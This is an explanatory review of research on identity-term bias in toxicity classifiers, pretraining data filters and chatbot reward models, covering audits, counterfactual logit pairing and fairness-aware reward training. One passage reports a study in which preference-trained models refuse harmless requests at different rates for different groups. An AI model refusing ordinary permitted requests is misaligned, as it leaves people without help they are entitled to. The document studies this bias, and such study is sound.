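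A larger set of human ratings supports this. After the strongest detoxification, raters considered most passages with a Perspective score above 0.75 harmless. One passage that scored 0.90 recommended a beer with "a hint of spiciness". Tightening the filter further to lower Perspective scores might therefore remove little real abuse and much harmless writing about gay people.

### What pretraining filters remove now

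Both experiments are dated, because they used small models that only continued text and had none of the post-training that turns a language model into a chatbot. But developers still filter web text before pretraining, and several recent audits have examined what the filters remove.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models. Those for Qwen, Gemma and OLMo describe toxicity classifiers, while those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 don't mention filtering for harm. Most developers don't release enough to reproduce their filters, so audits can cover only the public ones. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven of these on web pages from 2024 and calculated the share of each group's mentions that each filter would remove, counting only named people. Six of the filters are shown here. "Post-colonial" includes minorities in Western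 countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for OLMo's data | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
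| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The toxicity classifiers remove very little text, and at a threshold of 0.8 Perspective removes mentions of the four groups at almost the same rate. The other two classifiers remove mentions of women at roughly two to four times the rate for men. Subject matter explains some of this gap, since the Western women the harm filters removed most often were pornographic actors. The quality filters in the last two rows remove far more text and affect men more. They are also poor at finding abuse, since the Wikipedia filter kept about nine in ten of the sentences the harm filters had flagged.

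Named people are not identity terms. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) directly examined how filters treat sentences that mention transgender or cisgender people (people who aren't transgender). C4's word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The OLMo classifier flagged 20.5% and 23.0%, so of the two, only the crude word list looks biased here. However, the sample contains only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. If those filters catch a larger share of all writing about transgender people than of writing about cisgender people, the classifier could still remove a larger share of it overall, despite the similar rates within the sample.

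Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues had deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure isn't an error rate for ordinary web text. The students would have kept 16 sentences because they were first-person testimony, which is the closest these audits come to examining disclosure.

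Text written by a minority fares worse than these results on identity terms suggest. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open pretraining collections for African-American English (which they call African American Language). In one of them, they found it in only 0.007% of documents. Their counts imply that C4's word list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a dialect classifier had labelled as African-American English. Three native speakers checked a sample and recognized the dialect in fewer than half of the documents, many of which were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The word list also removed many texts that the speakers considered inappropriate or stereotyped.

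Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen of them, including the OLMo toxicity classifier, scored African-American English on average as less worth keeping than White-aligned English. The bias that Xu and colleagues traced to toxicity labels in 2021 therefore still affects dialect, but the newer evidence on identity terms is mixed.

Anthropic has since filtered pretraining data for another purpose, to remove dangerous capabilities while keeping harmless ones. Its Alignment Science blog describes scoring documents for harmfulness and removing those above a threshold. This kind of filter removes different content, so results for toxicity filters may not apply to it.

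None of the three audits trained a model on the text left after filtering, so they can show whose words are missing from the training data, but not whether a chatbot gives worse answers to people who use those words. Stranisci and Hardmeier plan to study how filtering affects the language of the resulting models.

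## Invariance training in a toxicity classifier

Jigsaw added harmless text to its training data so that its classifier would learn that "gay" isn't an insult. Invariance training is more direct, because it penalizes a model for responding differently to the two texts in a counterfactual pair. Garg and colleagues adapted the idea from research on defending classifiers against inputs altered slightly to fool them.

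### Three ways to make swapped comments score alike

Garg and colleagues compared three methods, all of which need a list of identity terms. They took 50 terms from Dixon and colleagues, used 35 in training, and kept the rest to test whether any benefit extended to terms not used in training.

Blindness replaces every listed term with the same marker. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then become identical text, so the model must give them the same score. The marker still shows that a comment mentions a group, but not which one.

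Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the identity terms swapped, and gives each copy the label of its original. If people labelled a comment about gay people harmless, the copy about straight people is also labelled harmless, but the classifier can still give the two comments different scores.

Counterfactual logit pairing, or CLP, is the only one of the three that penalizes the difference itself. For each comment *x*, it picks a swapped copy *x*′ at random. Training then minimizes the sum, over all comments, of

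*J*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)|.

- *g*(*x*) is the logit, the model's raw score for the comment, which can be any number.
- *f*(*x*) is the same score squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, which gives the predicted probability that the comment is toxic.
- *y* is the label that people gave the comment.
- *J* is the ordinary training loss, which is large when the model is confident and wrong.
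- |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)| is the distance between the raw scores of the comment and its swapped copy.
- λ sets how much equality counts against accuracy.

The original scores of 98% for "Some people are gay" and 2% for "Some people are straight" correspond to logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, so this pair would add 7.8λ to the loss. The penalty would be zero if both sentences had the same score, whether that was 14%, 61% or 98%.

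This is simple in a classifier because the output is a single number. A chatbot's open-ended answers need a different measure of similarity.

### What the methods gained and lost

The researchers trained each model ten times and tested it on comments from another forum. Their main measure was the average difference in predicted toxicity between a short, harmless comment and its swapped versions. They also measured how much the true negative rate (the share of harmless comments a model lets through) and the true positive rate (the share of toxic comments it catches) differed between pairs of identity terms. Smaller numbers are better in every column.

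| Method | Score difference, training terms | Score difference, other terms | Difference in true negative rate | Difference in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| CLP, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| CLP, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
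| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Augmentation barely helped, and on harmless template sentences it increased the difference from 0.180 to 0.226. Blindness and strong CLP almost eliminated the difference for the terms used in training. For other terms, blindness had no effect and CLP removed about a sixth of the difference at best, so developers can't count on these methods to cover groups whose terms they left out of training.

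Overall accuracy hardly changed, with an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. But Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021) found in *SS-BERT* that only 6% of the comments in the same Wikipedia collection contained any of 25 common identity terms, so even a large change in how a model treats those comments would barely affect the AUC.

Among comments that contained identity terms, Garg and colleagues found that with a 50% threshold, the models with smaller score differences let more harmless comments through but caught less abuse. With blindness and strong CLP, the share of abuse caught also varied more between the groups it named.

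The scores for sentences of the form "Some people are [identity]" show who gained and who lost.

| Method | gay | straight | Jewish | Muslim | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Every method lowered the score for "gay" and raised it for "straight". Blindness also raised the scores for "Jewish" and "Muslim". A website with a 50% threshold would have removed one of these five harmless sentences under the baseline, four under blindness, and none under CLP.

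### Why a disclosure gap can survive

CLP compares a comment with its swapped copies. A comment that contains no listed identity term has no swapped copies, so the penalty doesn't apply and the comment affects training only through *J*.

Suppose a sentence has logits *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ when it contains each of *k* identity terms, and *n* when it names no group. CLP penalizes every difference *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ, so the penalty is zero when all the *s*ᵢ equal a common value *c*, whatever that value is. The penalty does not constrain the difference *c* − *n*. The ordinary loss *J* determines that difference by fitting the labels, and if comments with identity terms are toxic more often than others, this pushes *c* above *n*. The same holds for blindness, where *c* is the score the sentence gets with the marker.

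If the word "gay" raises a comment's toxicity score, a forum user who writes "I'm gay" gets the higher score. Suppose a very simple model is trained on 10,000 comments and looks only at whether each one contains "gay", "straight" or neither. It fits the labels best when the score it gives each kind of comment equals the fraction of those comments labeled toxic.

| | Comments | Toxic | Score, no constraint | Score, "gay" equals "straight" | Score, all equal |
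|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "gay" | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 35% | 15% |
| With "straight" | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 35% | 15% |
| With neither | 8,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| **Group gap** | | | 50 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Disclosure gap** | | | 25 points | 25 points | 0 |

When a developer forces the two terms to score alike, the best common score is 35%, because 700 of the 2,000 comments containing either term are toxic. This removes the group gap but leaves the disclosure gap at 25 points, which is (60 + 10)/2 − 10 before the change and 35 − 10 after it. The penalty on "gay" falls from 50 points to 25, while the penalty on "straight" rises from zero to 25. On a website with a threshold of 30%, the unconstrained model would flag 400 harmless comments, all containing "gay". The equalized model would flag those 400 and another 900 harmless comments containing "straight".

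The average stays at 25 only because the two terms are equally common. With 1,500 comments containing "gay" and 500 containing "straight", the common score would be 47.5%, and the disclosure gap, which gives each identity equal weight, would grow from 25 to 37.5 points. The average penalty per comment would be 37.5 points both before and after, because equalizing the scores only redistributes the penalty between the two groups.

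If the developer also requires comments that name neither group to get the same score, the simple model scores every comment at 15%, the toxic share of the whole collection. This closes both gaps but makes the model useless, because its scores no longer distinguish toxic comments from others.

Real classifiers also use context. A model that recognizes insults can give a low score to "I'm gay" and a high one to abuse of gay people, so its common score needn't be near the average for all comments with identity terms. CLP probably achieved something like this, since at λ = 5 an identity term on its own scored 0.12 on average, while the marker used in blindness scored 0.54. CLP also cut false positives among comments with identity terms, which suggests that the disclosure gap shrank.

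But Garg and colleagues didn't report a score for any sentence like "Some people are tall", so it isn't clear whether CLP's 0.14 includes a penalty. For blindness, the best clue is the word "Christian", which wasn't among the training terms and so stayed in the text. The sentence containing it scored 0.16, while those with the marker scored 0.61. "Christian" is an imperfect control because it is also an identity term, but the 0.45 difference suggests that the marker itself had become a sign of toxicity.

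Common ways of measuring bias can miss this. In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) reviewed 146 papers and sorted their metrics into those that compare groups with each other and those that compare each group with a background. They put the measure used by Garg and colleagues in the second category, with the original comment as the background. But that comment also contains an identity term, so the measure still compares identities.

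Czarnowska and colleagues also point out that most metrics drop the sign of the difference, so a model that lowers the score for "gay" looks the same as one that raises the score for "straight". In their tests of a sentiment classifier, "cis" had the worst results of any gender term, which suggests that people who name a majority identity, though they rarely need to, can also get worse treatment.

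CLP could include the missing comparison, because it accepts any rule for generating *x*′, including one that removes the identity term. Google released CLP in 2023 for its machine-learning library TensorFlow, and the announcement describes the problem as wrong predictions when a sensitive attribute is "removed or replaced" (TensorFlow, 2023). But the example in TensorFlow's *Counterfactual Logit Pairing for Model Remediation* replaces the attribute. It compares an early Perspective score of 0.51 for "I am a lesbian" with 0.2 for "I am a man", and both sentences disclose an identity.

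### Comparing a term with a blank

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, compared each identity term with a blank. They worked with BERT, a language model that developers often adapt for classification. To estimate how much a word *w* contributes to a hate speech score *s*, they hid the word and recorded the change:

φ(*w*) = average of [ *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *w* hidden) ].

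They then added α Σ φ(*w*)² to the training loss, where the sum covers the identity terms in the comment and α sets the strength of the penalty. If *h* is the score with the word hidden, then for any two identity terms

|*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ| ≤ |*s*ᵢ − *h*| + |*s*ⱼ − *h*|.

Driving both differences on the right to zero therefore also makes the two terms equal. But two terms can be equal and both far from *h*, and CLP doesn't constrain their distance from *h*. Constraining that distance still only approximates a comparison with people who disclose nothing, because they are unlikely to write "I'm" followed by a blank.

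φ averages an identity term's contribution over many contexts. To create these contexts, the method replaces nearby words with alternatives from a language model before hiding the term. Because the penalty applies to the average, the classifier can still learn that the term is an insult in a particular phrase.

Kennedy and colleagues trained their classifiers on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, then tested them on 12,500 *New York Times* texts containing identity terms. They assumed these texts were free of hate. The ordinary classifier wrongly flagged 22% of them. The penalty cut this to 17% at α = 0.1 and 10% at α = 1.

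Deleting the identity terms from all text also reduced false positives to 10%, but the classifier then caught only 60% of the hate speech on Gab, compared with 69% for the version with α = 1. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, deletion caught slightly more hate speech than the penalty did, although it produced more false positives on the news texts.

After training, the classifier flagged far fewer harmless news texts about these groups. A smaller difference between groups wouldn't guarantee that improvement. All the news texts contained identity terms, so these results can't be used to measure the disclosure gap before or after training.

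Zhao and colleagues objected that identity terms are sometimes essential evidence, so a classifier shouldn't simply learn to ignore them. Their SS-BERT replaces this kind of penalty with an automatic estimate of how subjective a comment is, which the classifier receives as an extra input only when the comment contains an identity term. They reasoned that abuse of a group usually expresses opinions, while harmless comments about it are more often factual.

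SS-BERT slightly outperformed the paper's version of Kennedy and colleagues' method on four collections of comments, by margins mostly smaller than the variation between training runs. Compared with plain BERT, it reduced false positives from 227 to 214 on one set of tweets and from 750 to 738 on Wikipedia comments, but missed two or three more toxic comments in each set.

The design could work against disclosure, because people tend to write about their own lives in subjective terms. The extra input would count against a personal account that mentions being Muslim but not against the same account without the word. SS-BERT flagged a comment by someone who said they had been a Muslim for five years and criticized the religion, although people had labelled the comment harmless. Its subjectivity score was 0.73 out of 1. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether plain BERT also flagged it, so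 the subjectivity score may not have been the cause.

### Pairs that should score differently

Garg and colleagues use the term asymmetric counterfactuals for pairs of sentences that deserve different scores, such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". If training forces the two scores to be equal, the classifier must either miss the insult or flag a harmless remark.

They tried to avoid the problem by applying CLP only to harmless comments. When a comment is toxic because it invokes a stereotype about one group, swapping in another group usually makes it harmless, so the classifier shouldn't score the two versions the same. When the original is harmless, the swapped version usually is too, though there are exceptions, such as a comment about "black power" that becomes one about "white power".

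The restriction didn't work. Although the penalty never applied to toxic comments, the average score difference between a toxic comment and its swapped versions still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. This is probably because CLP changed how the model represents the words themselves. A neural network stores each word as a list of numbers, and training made these lists nearly alike for different identity terms. That makes it hard for the model to distinguish "gay" from "straight" in any comment, including an insult.

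This accounts for part of the abuse that CLP missed. At λ = 5, the model missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline caught, and one of the researchers judged 27 of them asymmetric. The model also caught 20 that the baseline missed, none of them asymmetric.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, instead filtered the swaps, keeping a swapped sentence only if GPT-2 rated it at least as likely as the original. For example, "Hispanics" can plausibly replace "Mexicans" in a demand that they go back to their own countries, but "women" can't. Training with the filtered swaps gave F1 scores of 73 on Gab and 82 on Stormfront, compared with 70 and 78 when CLP was applied to all swaps of harmless comments. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines how much hate speech a classifier catches with how often its flags are right.

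However, when members of the team chose the better of two swaps, they agreed with GPT-2 only 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The filter also depends on stereotypes that GPT-2 has learned. If a harmless sentence fits a stereotype about the group it names, GPT-2 may assign every swap a lower probability than the original. The sentence then has no counterfactuals, so the penalty does not protect it.

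Poor swaps may also explain a mixed result in Dutch. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) added between 15,000 and 49,000 swapped posts to a classifier's training data. Their measure of how much the label depended on the group fell from 0.36 to 0.011 or less on short harmless phrases, but rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32 on toxic ones. Whether the classifier caught abuse therefore depended more on who the target was. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the cause was unrealistic sentences, such as those produced when one of their methods changed "speak Dutch" to "speak Latina".

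### Newer classifiers

Some later methods adjust how high the scores are as well as the differences between them. In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) debiased filters that guard chatbots by training a small model on the outputs of three existing classifiers, using swapped copies of the training text. They then gave extra weight to groups whose harmless examples scored too high or whose harmful ones scored too low. The extra harmless examples keep their labels, so they pull the high scores down.

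This treatment lowered the hate score of a request for advice to give someone "just coming out as gay" from 0.50 to 0.02. A request for a funny meme celebrating Jewish culture fell from 0.39 to 0.01, and the Catholic version fell from 0.02 to 0, so the majority group didn't end up worse off, as "straight" did under blindness. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate successes. Their overall measure of fairness improved by 66% for hate, but it reflects only the variation between groups. They also removed a few asymmetric pairs, including one in which a search for a cool LGBTQ+ bar became a search for a "straight bar".

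Developers can now ask a general language model to classify comments instead of training a classifier. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four recent Chinese models on 421 sentence templates, filling each with seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. With the wording held constant, most differences in false positives between groups disappeared.

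Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups. It treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap.

Wang and Song compared each group only with the other six, so their main measure would miss a penalty that all seven shared. Their false positive rates limit how large that penalty could be. One of the models, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, mostly ones with reclaimed slurs, but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Even if it never flagged a harmless statement that named no group, the penalty for mentioning one of those other six groups would be at most 3.6 percentage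 points.

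## Reward models that mark down identity words

Reward models, whose scores guide a chatbot's post-training, could pick up the same bias against identity terms as toxicity classifiers. If a reward model gives lower scores to responses that contain "Muslim", the chatbot might learn to avoid the word, even when using it would help a Muslim user.

### Every possible one-word answer

Christian and colleagues tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all built on Google's Gemma 2 or a version of Meta's Llama 3. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as a response. The Gemma vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and the Llama vocabulary about 128,000, including parts of words, emoji and fragments of code.

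The two smallest models gave these scores:

| | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top | "love", 4.3 | "freedom", 3.4 |
| Average token | −5.3 | −6.8 |
| Identity term near the bottom | "blacks", −9.3 | "homosexuals", −11.3 |
| Lowest | "raping", −9.6 | ".assertFalse", −11.4 |

The Llama model scored only one token, a piece of code, lower than "homosexuals". The Gemma model's 22 lowest-scoring tokens included "blacks", along with slurs, "Hitler" and "murderers".

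These words are weak evidence about identity terms in general. People often use "blacks" and "homosexuals" disparagingly, so a low score for them may not carry over to "Black people" or "gay people". The Gemma model also gave "pathologist" the same score as "blacks", which suggests that a word can score near the bottom just because it is a strange answer. Ordinary names for demographic groups were rare among the lowest tokens of the other eight models.

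Christian and colleagues compared the reward models with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items taken from Wikipedia and pick the one they rank higher. They collected 1.8 million of these choices, covering 7,530 items, and had the models score the same items as the greatest thing, person or concept ever. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average, which is too low for the problem to be confined to the two smallest models.

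However, the visitors don't represent the public, they saw pictures, and their rankings differed from the models' on many other items. For example, the visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. One group's rank also can't show whether the models treat Black people worse than white people, or worse than an item such as "teachers".

The researchers also asked for the best and the worst thing ever, and added together each token's scores for the two prompts. For the small Gemma model, "Jews" had the lowest total of all tokens in both the Gemma and Llama vocabularies. A separate search for low-scoring two-token answers produced "Jews" next to a fragment of code for both the greatest and the worst thing.

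A reward model should score "Jews" very low as the worst thing ever, because that answer is antisemitic. The word's low score as the greatest thing ever is harder to justify, though few people would give that answer either. Other groups with low totals include "Africans", "Asians" and "Hispanics", but also "Whites" and "Germans". This model may therefore penalize naming any people at all, which would resemble a disclosure gap more than a group gap. Scores for "teachers" or "carpenters" would help show whether the penalty is specific to demographic groups.

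### Did harmlessness training cause it?

Christian and colleagues think the likely cause is that identity terms appear disproportionately in answers that people rejected as unsafe. Dixon and colleagues earlier found the same mechanism in toxicity classifiers, which were trained on a different kind of data.

As a simplified example, suppose a reward model gives an answer a score of *w* if it contains a certain identity term and 0 otherwise. The training loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so pairs in which both answers contain the term, or neither does, have no effect on *w*. If people reject the answer with the term in 80% of the remaining pairs, the model fits their choices best when σ(*w*) = 0.2, so *w* = ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.4. The term then lowers an answer's score by 1.4 points, regardless of the rest of its content.

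Some evidence comes from *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024), which audited Anthropic's widely used Helpful and Harmless dataset of human preferences. For the helpfulness part, people asked a chatbot for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful one. The audit found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness prompts, and "American" and "young" in the helpfulness prompts.

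That imbalance isn't enough to teach a reward model to mark down a term. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so a term in the prompt can't explain why people preferred one of them. The term would have to appear more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones.

The audit does suggest how this might happen. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 preferred answers from the harmlessness part and judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning the chatbot refused for safety reasons or explained the harm. Another 44.5% were failures, such as nonsense or a request for more information, and 43.7% were harmful. If a rejected answer insults Muslims and the preferred one is a string of punctuation, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to answers that use the word "Muslim".

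The low ranks the models gave sexual topics also fit the explanation, because safety training often treats sex as sensitive too. EloEverything's visitors ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th, while the models ranked it 5,913th.

But the preference data can't explain everything. The same developer trained the two smallest models on the same preferences, yet the lowest-scoring tokens are mostly about violence in one model and mostly code in the other. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced such differences to the language models from which developers build reward models. Llama-based reward models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The researchers found the same split in the original Llama and Gemma models, and it persisted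 when they trained new reward models on identical data. They studied words for values, so the result doesn't establish where the low scores for identity terms came from, but it does show that pretraining is a plausible rival explanation.

A controlled test would train three reward models from the same language model, varying only the preference data. The first would learn from helpfulness comparisons alone. The second would also get harmlessness comparisons, and the third would get harmlessness comparisons in which each identity term appeared equally often in preferred and rejected answers. If harmlessness training causes reward models to mark down identity terms, those terms should score much lower in the second model than in the other two, while scores for words such as "teachers" should change less.

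Chehbouni and colleagues ran a similar experiment, training three older language models on the helpfulness part of the dataset, on the whole dataset, and on a version that left out prompts containing any of 50 identity terms. They report that training on the dataset can make models refuse harmless requests at different rates for different groups. But they used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, so the experiment doesn't measure how a reward model would score the terms.

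### Identity statements placed before an answer

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, tested whole answers instead of single words. They put a short statement such as "I am a woman." in front of an answer and checked whether the reward model's preference changed. The statement is part of the answer, so it discloses the identity of whoever is giving the advice, not the user's.

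They used two measures. For auto-influence, the reward model compares two copies of the same answer that begin with different statements. If it prefers the copy with statement *p*₁ to the copy with *p*₂ in a share *w* of cases, the measure is

*ω* = *w* − 0.5,

which is zero for a model with no preference. For cross-influence, the statements go on two different answers, and the measure is the change in how often the model agrees with people about which answer is better:

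*α* = accuracy(*p*₁ on the better answer, *p*₂ on the worse) − accuracy(no statements).

Kumar and colleagues built reward models from seven language models with 350 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on the Anthropic dataset and on answers from four Reddit forums, where the answer with more upvotes counted as the preferred one. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on Reddit's legal advice forum agreed with people 79% of the time without any statements. The table shows how each statement affected that agreement.

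| Statement | Preferred to the same answer without it | Change in accuracy, statement on better answer only | Change in accuracy, statement on worse answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | 98.8% | +9.0 points | −18.0 points |
| "I am a man." | 93.0% | +1.6 points | −3.7 points |
| "I am black." | 99.4% | +8.0 points | −15.2 points |
| "I am hispanic." | 94.7% | +7.3 points | −11.6 points |
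| "I am white." | 90.6% | +0.8 points | −4.7 points |

Every identity statement raised the score this model gave an answer, which is the opposite of a penalty, and "I am a woman." and "I am black." raised it most. The other models trained on Reddit also gave their lowest score to the answer with no statement. The models may give higher scores to answers that open with anything personal, and Kumar and colleagues didn't include a statement such as "I am a teacher." to rule this out.

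On the Anthropic dataset, the direction changed, and the models scored answers with no statement higher than answers stating either gender. The results for race were noisier, but the models generally scored "I am white." about the same as no statement and "I am black." lowest. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a human self-description looks unnatural in these answers because a machine wrote them. The effects were much smaller on the harmlessness part alone than on the whole dataset, which is some evidence against harmlessness training as the cause, at least for self-descriptions.

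The seven language models had different preferences about the statements before reward training and similar ones afterwards. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the preference data. This is compatible with the lasting differences between Llama and Gemma, because the data could determine how a reward model scores self-descriptions while pretraining still influences how it scores words such as "freedom".

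Their remedy resembles counterfactual augmentation in toxicity classifiers. They made three extra copies of each training pair, put randomly chosen statements in front of the answers, and kept the original human choice. After retraining on this data, the reward model had almost no preference between "I am a woman." and "I am a man." The statements also affected its accuracy much less, and its performance on ordinary answers barely changed. Training on statements about race partly fixed the gender bias, and vice versa.

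The retrained model treated the identities equally, but it clearly preferred answers with no identity statement.

How much this matters depends on the size of the preference, which *ω* doesn't measure. A model that always scores the bare answer 0.01 points higher gets the same *ω* as one that scores it 10 points higher. Because accuracy hardly changed after the remedy, the margin was probably small compared with the difference between a good answer and a bad one. The preference is also reasonable in this setting, since a chatbot shouldn't introduce itself as a woman. It would be more worrying if the model also marked down answers that mention the user's identity for a good reason.

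### From the score to the chatbot

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, give the formula for the chatbot that reinforcement learning would ideally produce:

π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp( *r*(*x*, *y*)/β ) / *Z*(*x*).

- π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the chatbot gave answer *y* to request *x* before this training, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability afterwards.
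- *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score.
- β sets how strongly the training holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour.
- *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities for each request add up to 1.

Suppose a tenant writes "I'm Muslim. My landlord has kept my deposit." Before training against the reward model, the chatbot is equally likely to recommend a Muslim legal charity or a general one, and both would help. If the reward model scores the first answer 0.2 points lower because it contains "Muslim", and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(−2), or about 0.14, and its probability falls from 50% to 12%. A fairly small penalty on a word can therefore remove most of the answers that use it.

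The formula also shows that a disclosure matters only if it changes how the possible answers score relative to each other. A penalty that changes all the scores under one request by the same amount cancels out in *Z*(*x*), so the answers don't get worse if the reward model only penalizes the word "Muslim" in the tenant's own message. The same is true if every sensible answer has to mention Muslims, as with a question about the dates of Ramadan.

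This limits how much the one-word results can show about a chatbot. A chatbot was already unlikely to answer "homosexuals" when asked for the greatest thing ever, so a low score for that answer would hardly change its behaviour. In a full answer, accuracy and clarity may outweigh a penalty on one word. Christian and colleagues accept that it is unclear how these scores would interact with the rest of training. The 2026 study infers from the top-scoring words that chatbots trained on Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models would express different values, but it too works mainly with scores and words that don't name groups.

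Researchers could test the step directly by training two copies of a chatbot with reward models that differ only in how they score identity terms. They could then compare how often each copy uses those terms and how well it serves users who do and don't disclose an identity.

### Reward models trained to ignore identity

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, carried a change in a reward model all the way through to a chatbot. They took 35,567 examples from the Anthropic dataset that contained demographic keywords and sorted them into 60 bins by age, gender and race. The sorting was crude, with "gay" and "lesbian" counted as non-binary and "Middle Eastern" as white. They then trained a reward model to minimize the usual loss plus

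λ Σ MMD( *P*ₘ(*r*), *P*ₘ′(*r*) ),

where *P*ₘ(*r*) is the distribution of scores in bin *m*, the sum covers all pairs of bins, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. One version of the penalty compared all the answers together, and the other compared preferred and rejected answers separately.

The team used these reward models to train a chatbot based on Llama 3 8B. They tested it on yes-or-no decisions about other people, such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant. The figures measure how much a person's age, race and gender influenced the decision, so lower is better.

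| Chatbot | Race and gender stated | Race and gender implied by a name | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.007 | 0.334 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.018 | 0.224 | 0.121 |
| Penalty, answers separated | 0.009 | 0.158 | 0.084 |
| Penalty, answers together | 0.009 | 0.107 | 0.058 |

This is reasonable evidence that changes to a reward model can carry over to the chatbot, although the figures have no error margins. The gain was almost entirely for people whose race and gender the chatbot had to guess from a name. When the question stated race and gender, the penalty only undid most of the bias that the ordinary reward model had added.

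The results can't show whether users who disclose their identity are treated differently from those who don't, because the decisions concern third parties and every version of a question signals an identity. The training can't detect such a gap either, because every example contains a demographic keyword. As with CLP in toxicity classifiers, lowering the scores in all 60 bins equally would not increase the training penalty.

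Choi and colleagues instead require a reward model to predict the preferences of different groups about equally well. They trained on PRISM, a dataset that records the demographics of the people who gave the preferences. For each group *i*, let *q*ᵢ be the average probability that the model assigns to the answers this group preferred. In the simplest version of the method, training keeps

|*q*₁ − *q*ᵢ| ≤ γᵢ

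for every other group, where group 1 is a reference group and γᵢ is the difference the developer will tolerate. Each probability comes from two answers to the same prompt, so the arbitrary scale of reward scores doesn't distort the comparison.

They tested the result on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that can expose stereotypes. On questions without enough information to answer, the bias score of a small Gemma 2 model fell from 14.7 to between 6.8 and 13.0, depending on which definition of fairness they enforced. Accuracy on these questions dropped by at most about a point. Two other small models also became less biased.

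Choi and colleagues also offer a proof that a fairer reward model leads to a chatbot at least as fair, apart from a small error term. The proof relies on the fact that training makes higher-scoring answers more likely, but it isn't obvious that this settles how differences between groups carry over, so experiments are important. The paper's experiments used the reward model to choose among multiple-choice options or among ten answers from an existing chatbot, which is a weaker test than training a chatbot on its scores. Even if the proof holds, it covers only the gap between groups.

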